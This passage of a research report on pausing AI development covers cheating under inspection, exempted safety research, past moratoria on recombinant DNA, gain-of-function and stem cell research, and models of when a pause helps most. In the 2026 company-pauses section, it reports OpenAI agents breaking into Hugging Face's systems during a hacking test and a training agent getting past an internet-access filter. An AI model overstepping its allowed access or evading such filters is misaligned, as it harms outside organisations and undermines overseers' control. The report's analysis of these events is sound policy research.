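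Cheating becomes more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. Gan supposes that both countries stop and that the follower then secretly resumes. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to match the leader's halted model. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because its computing power would have grown. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret project would therefore find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

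In Gan's main example, a country complies if cheating carries about a 32% chance of being caught in time, because its rival would then resume and the secret advance would gain little. Inspectors have to work harder as the time available to catch a cheat shrinks, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan had no evidence for the values he assigned to survival, national power and research costs, so these figures are less informative than the reason behind them, which is that growing inputs make the same inspection system less effective each year.

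A 32% chance of detection is also weak protection if deterrence fails. It is enough to make cheating unattractive to a country that weighs its interests as Gan assumes, but a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time.

### Exempted work

Most proposed pauses allow some research that helps hazardous research. The AI Futures Project proposes a temporary pause in which all computing power is used to serve customers. Companies could still stockpile data for later training, and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A company might also pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and send it back. The project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on what customers do with their models.

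Safety research is the most important exemption, and the AI Futures Project expects most of it to mix safety with capability. In one of the Project's proposals, 70% of computing power serves customers, 25% goes to safety research and 5% goes to capability research. The Project assumes that the safety work advances capability as much as another 5% would. Under Gan's equations, the final system arrives in month 33.1 if capability research gets 5% of computing power, and in month 28.2 if it gets 10%. This spillover would therefore shorten the delay by about a third, from 15 months to 10.

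The same ratio of one to five has a larger effect on a full pause in which safety research receives 55% of computing power. A fifth of that is 11%, which is enough for capability to advance at nearly half its normal speed even though capability research is officially stopped. The net delay from a 12-month pause would fall from 5.2 months to about 3. Safety researchers would still gain about 17 months of ordinary learning before the final system arrives, compared with 19 without any spillover. On these numbers, exempting safety research from the pause is well worthwhile, provided that the exempted work really is safety research.

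To discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety research, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of the exempted work. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then pay for the research alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies may avoid using their best methods in safety experiments if others will see them, which would make the experiments less relevant. Published results can also reach rivals outside the agreement. The project suggests starting with a safety allocation of about 5%, small enough to tolerate even if companies used all of it for capability research, and raising it if little capability progress results.

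### Research before approval

Some rules let companies develop a technology but make them wait for permission to use it. If companies expect this wait, they may do less research beforehand, which would delay the technology by more than the approval period.

*The Effect of Uncertainty in Regulatory Delay on the Rate of Innovation* (Braeutigam, 1979) uses a mathematical model of a single regulated firm to study how regulatory delay affects research. The firm decides how much to spend on research, and spending more makes early success more likely. It then waits for a regulator's decision, pays legal costs during the wait, and earns profits only afterwards. A longer wait makes those profits less valuable today, so the firm spends less on research. One of the paper's examples is a large aluminium grain car that the Southern Railway wanted to use to offer much lower prices. Barge companies objected,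 and the regulator did not finally approve the prices until August 1965, four years after they were due to take effect.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a two-year wait reduces the present value of those profits by about 18%. If an AI developer responded by cutting its research computing by 18%, it would have its final system in month 19.1 instead of month 18, according to Gan's equations. The regulator's two-year wait would be added to that extra month. The response could be larger, since a firm may abandon a project that was barely profitable.

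Uncertainty about the length of the wait, by contrast, slightly increases the research a firm does. Braeutigam compares a certain two-year wait with an equal chance of one, two or three years. An innovation that earns $1 million a year is worth $8.18 million in the certain case and $8.22 million on average in the uncertain one, because an early approval adds more value than a late one removes. The difference grows with the range of possible waits. With an even chance of no wait or a ten-year wait, the innovation is worth 13% more than with a certain five-year wait. A government that wants to discourage hazardous research should therefore prefer a fixed approval period to an unpredictable one with the same average.

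These results assume that the firm has no rivals, does not mind risk and has no extra costs when approval comes earlier or later than planned. A firm that strongly dislikes risk, or that has to schedule factories and staff around the approval date, may do less research under uncertainty. The model also assumes that the innovation earns nothing, or much less, until the regulator approves it. An AI company that can use an unapproved system for its own research has a reason to build it quickly however long approval takes.

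## What happened to research in past moratoria

The best evidence on what researchers do during a pause comes from a few cases in which scientists, governments or companies stopped some research or stopped funding it. The relevant facts about each case are what stopped, what continued, how much protective research people did in the meantime, and what changed afterwards.

The moratoria on recombinant DNA and altered viruses were about safety. The American limits on stem cell research arose from a moral objection, but economists measured their effect on research much more carefully than anyone did for the other two. Two AI companies also paused some of their work in 2026.

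### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing an experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. He planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After another biologist objected, Berg postponed that part of the experiment and arranged a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) reports that about 100 scientists reviewed existing knowledge of these viruses at the conference in January 1973 and found no evidence that any of them caused cancer in humans. This protective research took place a year and a half before the moratorium began.

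New methods soon made it possible to join DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to other viral DNA or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria. The committee asked scientists to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria but did not ask them to stop, and the rest of molecular biology continued.

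Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that everyone observed the moratorium. Both had helped bring it about, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also says that everyone observed it, and adds that many scientists protested.

The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most of the protective work in that time was preparation for the conference. Three expert panels were supposed to draft reports on different kinds of experiment. The panel on plasmids started in November and wrote an extensive analysis of possible hazards. According to Fredrickson, the panel on animal viruses arrived without realising that its draft was due, and wrote one the night before the conference opened.

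About 150 scientists attended the Asilomar conference for three and a half days, a total of 525 person-days, or a little over two person-years. Not all of that was protective research, since reviewing scientific progress was one of the meeting's two purposes, according to the organisers' summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). The NIH created a committee to evaluate the hazards in October 1974, but it first met immediately after the conference. The scientists at Asilomar had little data on how dangerous the research was when they decided that it should resume.

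Seven months is a short time to design, fund and carry out experiments on risk. The moratorium also prevented the most direct test, because finding out whether gut bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA can harm an animal requires making such bacteria, and that was one of the deferred experiments. The molecular biologist Philippe Kourilsky, whom Fredrickson quotes, recalled that one of the confusing things about Asilomar was that people could not see how to learn the real size of the risk without experimenting and so taking some of it.

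More of the experimental safety work came after the moratorium than during it, under guidelines the NIH issued in 1976. These banned some experiments and required others to use physical containment, biological containment or both. Biological containment means using organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, so scientists who wanted to do the riskier permitted experiments needed somebody to breed suitable bacteria. Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama produced the best-known weakened strain of *E. coli*, which depended on nutrients that the human gut does not supply. In the late 1970s, scientists at the NIH put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

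Like the Austrian pollution standards, the guidelines gave people a reason to do this work, because its results would let scientists do experiments they wanted to do. The seven-month moratorium offered a weaker incentive, because ending it did not require any particular safety result.

The safety research mostly showed that the danger was smaller than people had feared. Regulators relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer report that scientists had by then done millions of them without any documented harm to public health. Without the safety research, the strict rules might have lasted much longer. But the case gives little evidence about how quickly researchers can make a technology safer when it really is dangerous.

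Better laboratory safety was the main practical gain. Biologists had previously handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that most of the precautions would not have been useful if the feared organisms had turned out to be harmless, but that better physical containment was valuable anyway. Berg and the geneticist George Church both consider this containment one of the conference's most important results. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without a moratorium, because laboratory safety had already become a concern as scientists from other fields began working with microbes.

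### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial experiments make a virus more contagious or more deadly, usually to learn whether the same change could happen in nature. After safety incidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the US government paused funding for some of this work while it reviewed the risks. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) put the pause into effect on 17 October.

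The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. The U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped such work under contracts and asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily. The NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the number later rose to 21.

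Almost half of these projects resumed before the pause ended. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, citing an interview with Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, reports that 10 projects on influenza or MERS received exemptions. Collins called the other 11 "probably obsolete" by the end of the pause and expected any scientists who wanted to continue to submit new proposals.

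The pause left out a lot of related research. Scientists could still study natural viruses, track influenza outbreaks, build computer models and experiment with isolated viral genes. The pause also did not apply to work with private or foreign funding.

One laboratory's work shows how hard it can be to classify research done during a pause. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had led one of the two bird flu studies that started the controversy in 2012. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, he says his team had been looking for mutations that help bird flu viruses copy their genes in mammalian cells, using a system that contained no live virus. Once the pause ended, he planned to propose testing the same mutations in viruses. The team had found a safer way to study the question, but it had also built up a list of mutations to test in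 riskier experiments, which is a small example of an overhang.

ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the US health department's office for emergency preparedness, describes two influenza projects that the pause affected. Their funds stayed within the same awards and paid for other research that was not gain-of-function. The scientists probably moved to the nearest permitted topic, given the earlier evidence on how they change direction. ASPR doesn't say whether any of this work made influenza less dangerous.

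The protective work prompted by the pause was mainly an assessment of the research itself. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, commissioned a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits and a paper on ethics. The National Academies held two symposia. The board finished its recommendations in June 2016, 20 months after the pause began.

The government had intended the process to take 12 months, but it took 38. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (19 December 2017) came a year and a half after the board had finished. Officials spent at least part of that time turning the recommendations into rules. A pause can therefore continue long after most of the research that justified it is complete. The delay was longer for the two influenza projects, which did not get their funds back until 2019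 because they needed a further review.

It's unclear how much of the assessment depended on the pause. The board's consultants could have estimated the risks of an accident while the experiments continued, but officials and scientists might have treated the study as less urgent. The pause also prevented the most worrying federally funded experiments, except those with exemptions, while the board was deciding whether such work was acceptable.

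The result was a review process with eight criteria. By ASPR's count, it has covered only four projects. Reviewers accepted the two influenza projects with changes meant to lower the risks and increase the benefits. Officials referred the other two projects in 2019 and 2024, and reviewers rejected the parts that involved enhanced viruses.

Critics had doubts about the process from the start. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called it a small step forward. One criterion was that no safer method could answer the scientific question equally well. Lipsitch thought this would always be true if the question was whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, because only the dangerous experiment could answer it. The reviewers found that neither influenza project had an equally effective, safer alternative. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins would have preferred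 to see the process working before the pause ended.

The issue also did not stay settled for long. In 2025 the NIH announced that, under a new executive order, it would end or suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the government wrote another policy. This time it would accept no requests for exceptions.

### Stem cells, from 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining these cells meant destroying embryos. Scientists could use federal money to study existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not to create or study new ones. The policy did not restrict private, state or local funding. President Obama overturned it in March 2009.

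The stem cell case is useful mainly as evidence of how scientists respond when a government stops paying for research they want to do. It was not a pause in a risky technology, and nobody was using the time to make stem cells less dangerous. The closest equivalent to protective research would have been the search for similar cells that do not come from embryos.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured that response. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted separately the later papers by American and foreign scientists that cited them. American science was losing ground to other countries in many fields at the time, so a simple count could have made a general trend look like an effect of the policy. To allow for this, they did the same with papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields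 had grown out of discoveries made in 1998 and excited biologists, but the policy did not affect RNA interference.

Suppose American scientists publish half of all papers on RNA interference throughout the period, and half of all stem cell papers before the policy. If they then publish only 41 stem cell papers for every 100 published elsewhere, the estimated effect of the policy is a 59% fall. The actual calculation also adjusted for the age of each cited paper and for differences between individual papers.

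| Period | American stem cell output, relative to what the comparison predicts |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

If each year counts equally, American scientists lost the equivalent of almost three years of expected output over these seven years. But the gap narrowed, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. The August policy came too late to explain all of the fall in 2001. Furman and colleagues think the disputed presidential election of 2000 had already made scientists uncertain about future funding, and the new administration had suspended decisions on grant applications.

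The recovery was strongest at universities that could find other money. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33% on average and recovered almost completely after 2003, while output at other American institutions fell by 46% and only partly recovered. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support for it by 2006. Several states also promised money, but the first grants came only at the end of 2005, after the recovery had begun. Scientists with federal grants for work on the approved cell lines had to keep separate laboratories for work on newer lines, so some of the new money presumably paid for duplicate equipment.

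The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the policy increased total funding by prompting states, companies and donors to contribute. Private money may have roughly matched public money in the years after 2001, although there are no good figures. Furman and colleagues' results make a quick increase in American research seem unlikely, but new funders seem to have helped it recover. A government that tries to delay a popular technology by withdrawing its own money might therefore slow research for a few years until others replace the funds.

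Work also shifted abroad. The number of papers by American scientists alone fell sharply, while the number they wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for the field. Because the headline figures compare the United States with the rest of the world, they do not clearly show whether the technology was delayed overall.

Suppose that, without the policy, American and foreign scientists would each have published 100 papers. If the Americans publish 41 and the others still publish 100, the world loses 30% of its research. If the Americans publish 58 and the others publish 142, the world loses none, and the net delay would be close to zero. The method would show a 59% fall in American research in both cases.

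The study gives only limited evidence on whether scientists moved to neighbouring topics. Furman and colleagues expected many to switch to adult or animal stem cells, so they did not use those fields as their main comparison. If Americans had simply switched, their share of papers on those topics should have grown, but in the raw counts it fell slightly from 2003. This may be because many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell, so less money for one kind also held back work on the others. Counting citations to older papers is also a poor way to detect scientists who leave for an entirely new line of research.

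### Company pauses in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts at a task) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August. It began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

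OpenAI announced a broader pause in September 2026 after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use in which its most capable models operate software tools. It would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. That condition gives its staff a direct reason to work on safeguards, much as the 1976 guidelines did for biologists, but OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are good enough.

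Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused the riskier simulated tasks used to train its models. It also reported moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

That transfer is large compared with the earlier count of 119 safety staff at Anthropic, even if that count was too low. If the engineers stayed for three months, they would contribute about 38 person-years. But they came from product work, which would probably have continued during a pause in training. Reliability and privacy work may also do little to prevent the most serious dangers from AI. From the figure, we can tell how quickly a company can reassign people, but not how much they then learned.

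Both companies also stopped some protective research. Testing what AI agents can do is one of the main ways to find out whether they are dangerous, but the Hugging Face attack began in such a test. As with recombinant DNA, the experiments that would measure the danger could themselves cause harm. Safety researchers would need more secure places to run these experiments before a pause could add much knowledge about the danger.

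All this information comes from announcements about what the companies stopped and whom they moved. There are no comparable measurements of how much safety research they did during the pauses, or would have done without them. On 26 August, while the largest training run was on hold, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on the Hugging Face attack. These reports are protective research, but the attack would probably have prompted them even if training had continued.

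### How far the cases can be trusted

| Case | What stopped | What continued | Protective work during the pause | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, about 7 months | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Other molecular biology | Expert panels and a conference | Strict guidelines, weakened bacteria, risk tests, safer laboratories |
| Gain-of-function, 38 months | US funding for 21 projects, of which 10 later resumed | Work on natural viruses, work with other funders | Risk assessment, ethics paper, two symposia | A review process that has covered four projects |
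| Stem cells, 2001–2009 | US federal funding for work on new cell lines | Work on older lines, work with other funders | Not applicable | American output recovered by 2007, with more foreign collaboration |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks or more | Other work, including preparations to release Astra | Reports on the attack, otherwise unmeasured | Training resumed |
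| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and use of top models with software tools | Work outside those limits | Unmeasured | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier training tasks, outside hacking tests | Other training | 150 engineers moved, results unmeasured | Too early to tell |

There is no record in either biological safety case of hundreds of halted scientists moving into protective research. This is weak evidence that they would not do so in a future pause. Even if half of all pauses caused such a large shift, two pauses chosen at random would both lack one a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker still because scientists and officials designed these two pauses to stop a few experiments while leaving most careers intact, so few people needed to move.

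Most of the pauses were also too short to test the larger effects described in earlier sections. A field can't train many new researchers in seven months, let alone two weeks. The gain-of-function pause was long enough, but it held back only 11 projects for its full length. Nothing in the record resembles a ten-year halt to a major industry, which would free thousands of researchers and a large stock of equipment for other work.

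The virus and stem cell policies restricted funding but left the work legal, so they are better evidence about how scientists find new funders than about what scientists do when nobody may continue the research. The recombinant DNA moratorium did stop the work, but it depended on agreement within a small community. Biologists had no large industry waiting to use the results, and they expected to resume soon.

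The remaining evidence is harder to interpret because accidents and alarming experiments lead people both to call for a pause and to do more safety research. If safety research rises after an accident followed by a pause, some of the rise would have happened without the pause. In the recombinant DNA case, the first conference on tumour viruses is an example of what concern could achieve without a pause.

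Applying Furman and colleagues' method to protective research could reduce this problem. Researchers could, for example, take important papers on laboratory safety, vaccines or outbreak detection from before the 2014 pause, count how often American and foreign scientists built on them afterwards, and compare the results with those for a similar field that the pause did not affect. The pause involved only 21 projects, so the effect might be too small to detect. An AI company could produce better evidence more easily by recording how many people and how much computing power it devotes to safety before, during and after each pause, and publishing the results.

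## When in a technology's development extra research is worth most

A year of protective research can be worth much more at one stage of a technology's development than at another, even if the same people do it. The moratorium on recombinant DNA, for example, came before biologists had made the organisms they feared, so they had little to test. If they had paused later, they could have studied those organisms, but they would have made the first ones without the safeguards.

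### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives one main reason to do protective work late, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about its form, its likelihood and the best ways to reduce it. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer and may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because people would have better tools by then.

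Other kinds of work are worth more early. Course setting means checking whether researchers are working on the right things and redirecting them if not. An early correction improves all later work. Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills, influence or efficiency that need little upkeep, for example by taking a degree at the start of a career. Growth means using work now to get more work later. Ord estimated that invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned that a field that grows too fast may lose quality, change its values or collapse.

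He also mentioned that some work must be done in sequence, but he was least certain about this consideration. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

Ord's argument about how to schedule work before a danger arrives also applies to delay. Suppose 100 researchers face a danger ten years away, and the value of their direct research will rise steadily from a tenth of its full value now to its full value just before the danger arrives. In a two-year pause now, they could do 200 person-years of direct research, worth as much as 20 person-years at full value. If they instead used the pause to recruit and train 20 colleagues, the newcomers' work over the ten years after the pause would be worth 110. A two-year pause at the end would give the original 100 researchers 200 person-years at full value. An early pause is therefore more useful for building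 a field, and a late one for direct research.

Ord still wanted some specific research early. Such research can show whether a danger is credible, make the subject respectable to academics, and give donors and recruits something concrete to support. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. Nearsightedness is a weaker objection to AI safety research now than it was in 2014, because researchers can experiment on capable models, but it still applies to systems that nobody has built.

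Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the same idea to argue that AI is more likely to turn out well if it takes years, not weeks, to go from near human level to far beyond it. During those years, safety researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with.

### Bostrom's burst of progress

Bostrom builds this advantage into a model of AGI with two main phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy. Until then, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they do not know the final design, so he assumes moderate progress. Phase 2 is a deliberate wait before deploying that system widely. Researchers can now examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work.

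He expects very rapid progress at first, which he calls a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as researchers use up the easier improvements. After about 16 months, it returns to roughly its Phase 1 rate, and eventually only slow, fundamental research remains. The rates below are his assumptions. The last column shows how they change the risk from a system that would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers deployed it as soon as it was ready.

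| Stage | Length | Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before the system exists | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% | 50% |
| Phase 2, very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Phase 2, fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Phase 2, moderate progress | 5 years | 5% (10% in some versions) | 20% |
| Phase 2, very slow progress | No limit | 2% | 17% after ten more years |

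Each reduction applies to the remaining risk, so after 1.3 years of waiting the risk is 50% × 0.3^0.3 × 0.75, or about 26%. In Phase 1, the same reduction would take almost 13 years at 5% a year, or a little over six years at 10%.

The model then looks for the wait that gives people alive today the best prospects, since they lose lives and benefits while they wait. The results depend on how long Phase 1 lasts and on the starting risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if the system were launched at the very beginning, before any safety progress. Bostrom reports these optimal pauses for three of his eight scenarios:

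| Length of Phase 1 | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years, at 10% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 years, at 10% a year | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The first scenario uses 5% a year for the moderate stage of Phase 2, and the other two use 10%. Pauses are shorter after a long Phase 1 because researchers have already removed much of the risk.

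Of the 44 pauses that the model recommends across all eight scenarios, 32 end exactly when a stage does. The very fast stage ends after 3.6 months, the fast stage after 1.3 years and the moderate stage after 6.3 years. If a user assumed instead that the very fast stage lasted six months, the recommended pause would often be six months. The model shows why developers should stop waiting when progress slows, but its users have to assume when that will happen.

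Removing the burst greatly changes the advice. The next table uses Bostrom's equations and other settings, with no Phase 1, but replaces the stages with a constant reduction of 5% a year.

| Starting risk | Optimal pause with the burst | Optimal pause at a constant 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | Under a month |
| 50% | 1.3 years | About 9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | About 17 years |

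Without the burst, a moderately dangerous system is hardly worth delaying, while a very dangerous one is worth delaying for many years. The recommendation of a short pause for both therefore depends on the burst, but the finding that higher risk justifies a longer wait holds with or without it.

Time with the finished system also helps developers learn how dangerous it is. In another version of the model, developers do not know the risk at first and test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. With the rates in the first table, the first three tests come after about 2, 7 and 20 months, and the fourth only after six years, so most of the information arrives early. In the scenario with a five-year Phase 1 at 10% a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a different scenario, testing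 shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers no longer hold back systems that seem safe enough.

### Why the model can favour hurrying

If developers can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best strategy in the model is often to speed up Phase 1 and then pause. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year during a five-year Phase 1. If the five years are fixed, the best pause afterwards is 9.4 months, and the system launches after almost 5.8 years with a risk of 9.4%. If developers can skip Phase 1, the best strategy is to do so and pause for 1.3 years. The system then launches four and a half years earlier with a risk of 10.5%. The risk is only about one percentage point higher because the skipped years are those in which it falls most slowly.

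Moving quickly is no longer the best strategy in the model when the starting risk is high enough. With a starting risk of 80% in the same scenario, the best strategy is to use all five years of Phase 1 and then wait another 2.2 years.

The result also depends on assuming that researchers make the same rapid progress with the finished system whether they have had five years to prepare or none. But during Phase 1, a field does the recruiting, training and course setting that Ord thought most valuable early. If the field grows by 20% a year, it has about 2.5 times as many researchers after five years. With the square-root returns used earlier for duplicated work, they make progress about 1.6 times as fast as the original group would. If Bostrom's rates describe the larger field, the original group would only reduce the risk from 20% to 13.3% in 1.3 years. Hurrying would then add almost four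 percentage points of risk instead of one.

Bostrom gives a practical reason to focus on a pause after AGI exists. Technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, but company leaders and governments may be able to choose when to deploy it. He also says that an early pause could backfire, because people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good.

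### Dangers before the final stage

In Bostrom's model, the AI system can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so waiting until late in development to pause does not add risk during the earlier stages. That assumption is reasonable if developers can keep the finished system from doing harm while they study it, but it fits an engineered virus poorly, because the virus could leak from the laboratory as soon as someone makes it.

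Bostrom considers that AI systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If the death rate from all causes doubles when AGI becomes possible, the best pause in the scenario without a Phase 1 falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months for a starting risk of 20%, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 80%.

Gan's model includes state risk from existing systems and step risk from each advance throughout the 18-month path to the final system. In the simplest version, the developer resumes after a pause exactly where it stopped and then follows its original path. An extra month of safety research saves

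v = mA − w

where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w is the hazard of operating the current system for a month. Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over time, so a total of 1.386 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

At the start of the path, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause saves about 0.117. The value of pausing then falls, because the current system becomes more dangerous while less danger remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. After month 15.9, pausing does more harm than good. That point moves to month 16.7 if the computing power freed by the pause goes to safety research, and to month 14.8 if all the computing power serves customers.

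In this version, the best time is therefore the beginning, the opposite of what Bostrom's model suggests. This is partly because safety research works faster in Gan's model before the final system exists. Researchers in Gan's model, working with their usual share of computing power from the start of the path, remove about 64% of all later danger in a year. Those in Bostrom's model remove 5% or 10% a year in Phase 1 and reach 70% only in the burst. Gan's path begins with systems that are already very capable, so the two models could be reconciled if much of the burst comes before AGI.

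Neither rate was measured. Gan chose the 64% to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project that a set of safety rules could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%, and treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause. If the rules would lower the risk for some reason other than extra research, the 64% is weak evidence of how much research lowers it.

### Knowledge that loses value

Safety knowledge can become less useful as the technology changes. A method for detecting deception in one kind of AI model may fail on a model with a different design, and a vaccine may fail against a new strain. This is a reason to do research later, when fewer changes are still to come.

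Gan assumes that knowledge loses value as AI systems become more capable, not as time passes. Existing knowledge therefore keeps its value during a pause and starts losing it again when development resumes. In Cook and Corlouer's model, knowledge loses about 3% of its value a year, even during a pause.

Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which a developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. After the pause, the developer follows its original path a year late. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

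| Productivity of safety research at the end of the path, compared with the start | Knowledge that stays useful to the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

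Waiting is clearly better only when stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is about three percentage points. By month 9.2, the developer has covered only about 18% of the range of capability. Research is then 22% more productive than at the start, and 57% of what researchers learn stays useful to the end, compared with 50% of what they learn at the start. A month of research at that point therefore provides about 39% more protection at the end of the path than a month at the start. Development speeds up so much that most of the improvement in tools comes too late to use without exposing the developer to serious danger.

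A threefold rise in productivity is also much smaller than the burst in Bostrom's model. When the system is ready, the rate at which safety research reduces risk rises to about 23 times its earlier level if progress had been 5% a year, or 11 times if it had been 10%. An increase that large would make waiting more beneficial than the table shows.

Limits on monthly danger restrict when a pause can start. Gan tests the last case in the table against several such limits. If the hazard rate may not exceed 0.15 a month, or about a 14% chance of catastrophe each month, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it started earlier, the knowledge gained would fade too much to protect people from the final systems. If it started later, the hazard rate would exceed the limit before the pause began. At Gan's stricter limit of about 0.05 a month, no 12-month pause works,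 and a pause starting immediately would have to last 35.5 months. A single well-timed pause may therefore not be enough, and developers may also have to do more safety research after it.

### Whether the late pause would happen

A pause planned for later might never happen. In the last case of Gan's table, a guaranteed pause now would lower the risk by 44.8 points, and a pause in month 9.2 would lower it by 47.9. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the later pause is at least 94% likely to happen.

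Bostrom's rates lead to a very different answer. A 1.3-year pause in Phase 1, at 5% a year, removes about 6% of the risk, while one that begins when the system is ready removes 48%. The later pause is then better even if it has only a 14% chance of happening. Disagreement about when to pause therefore depends mostly on how much faster safety research becomes once the system exists, and on how much danger comes before then.

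Competition makes a late pause harder, because developers must hold back a finished system that they could sell and that governments may want for military use. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone, since this needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead at present and that any lead is only a few months. A four-month lead would be long enough for the very fast stage, which removes 30% of the risk, but not for the year of fast progress after it. To pause for the full 1.3 years, the leader would need its rivals to stop too.

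A late pause may also be too short for research whose steps must follow one another. If a safety method takes eight years of such steps, researchers can finish it in a 1.3-year pause only if they have already completed most of it. They should therefore start such work early, even if they expect the late pause to be much more productive. Nearsightedness makes this difficult, since a long project they start early may not suit the final system.

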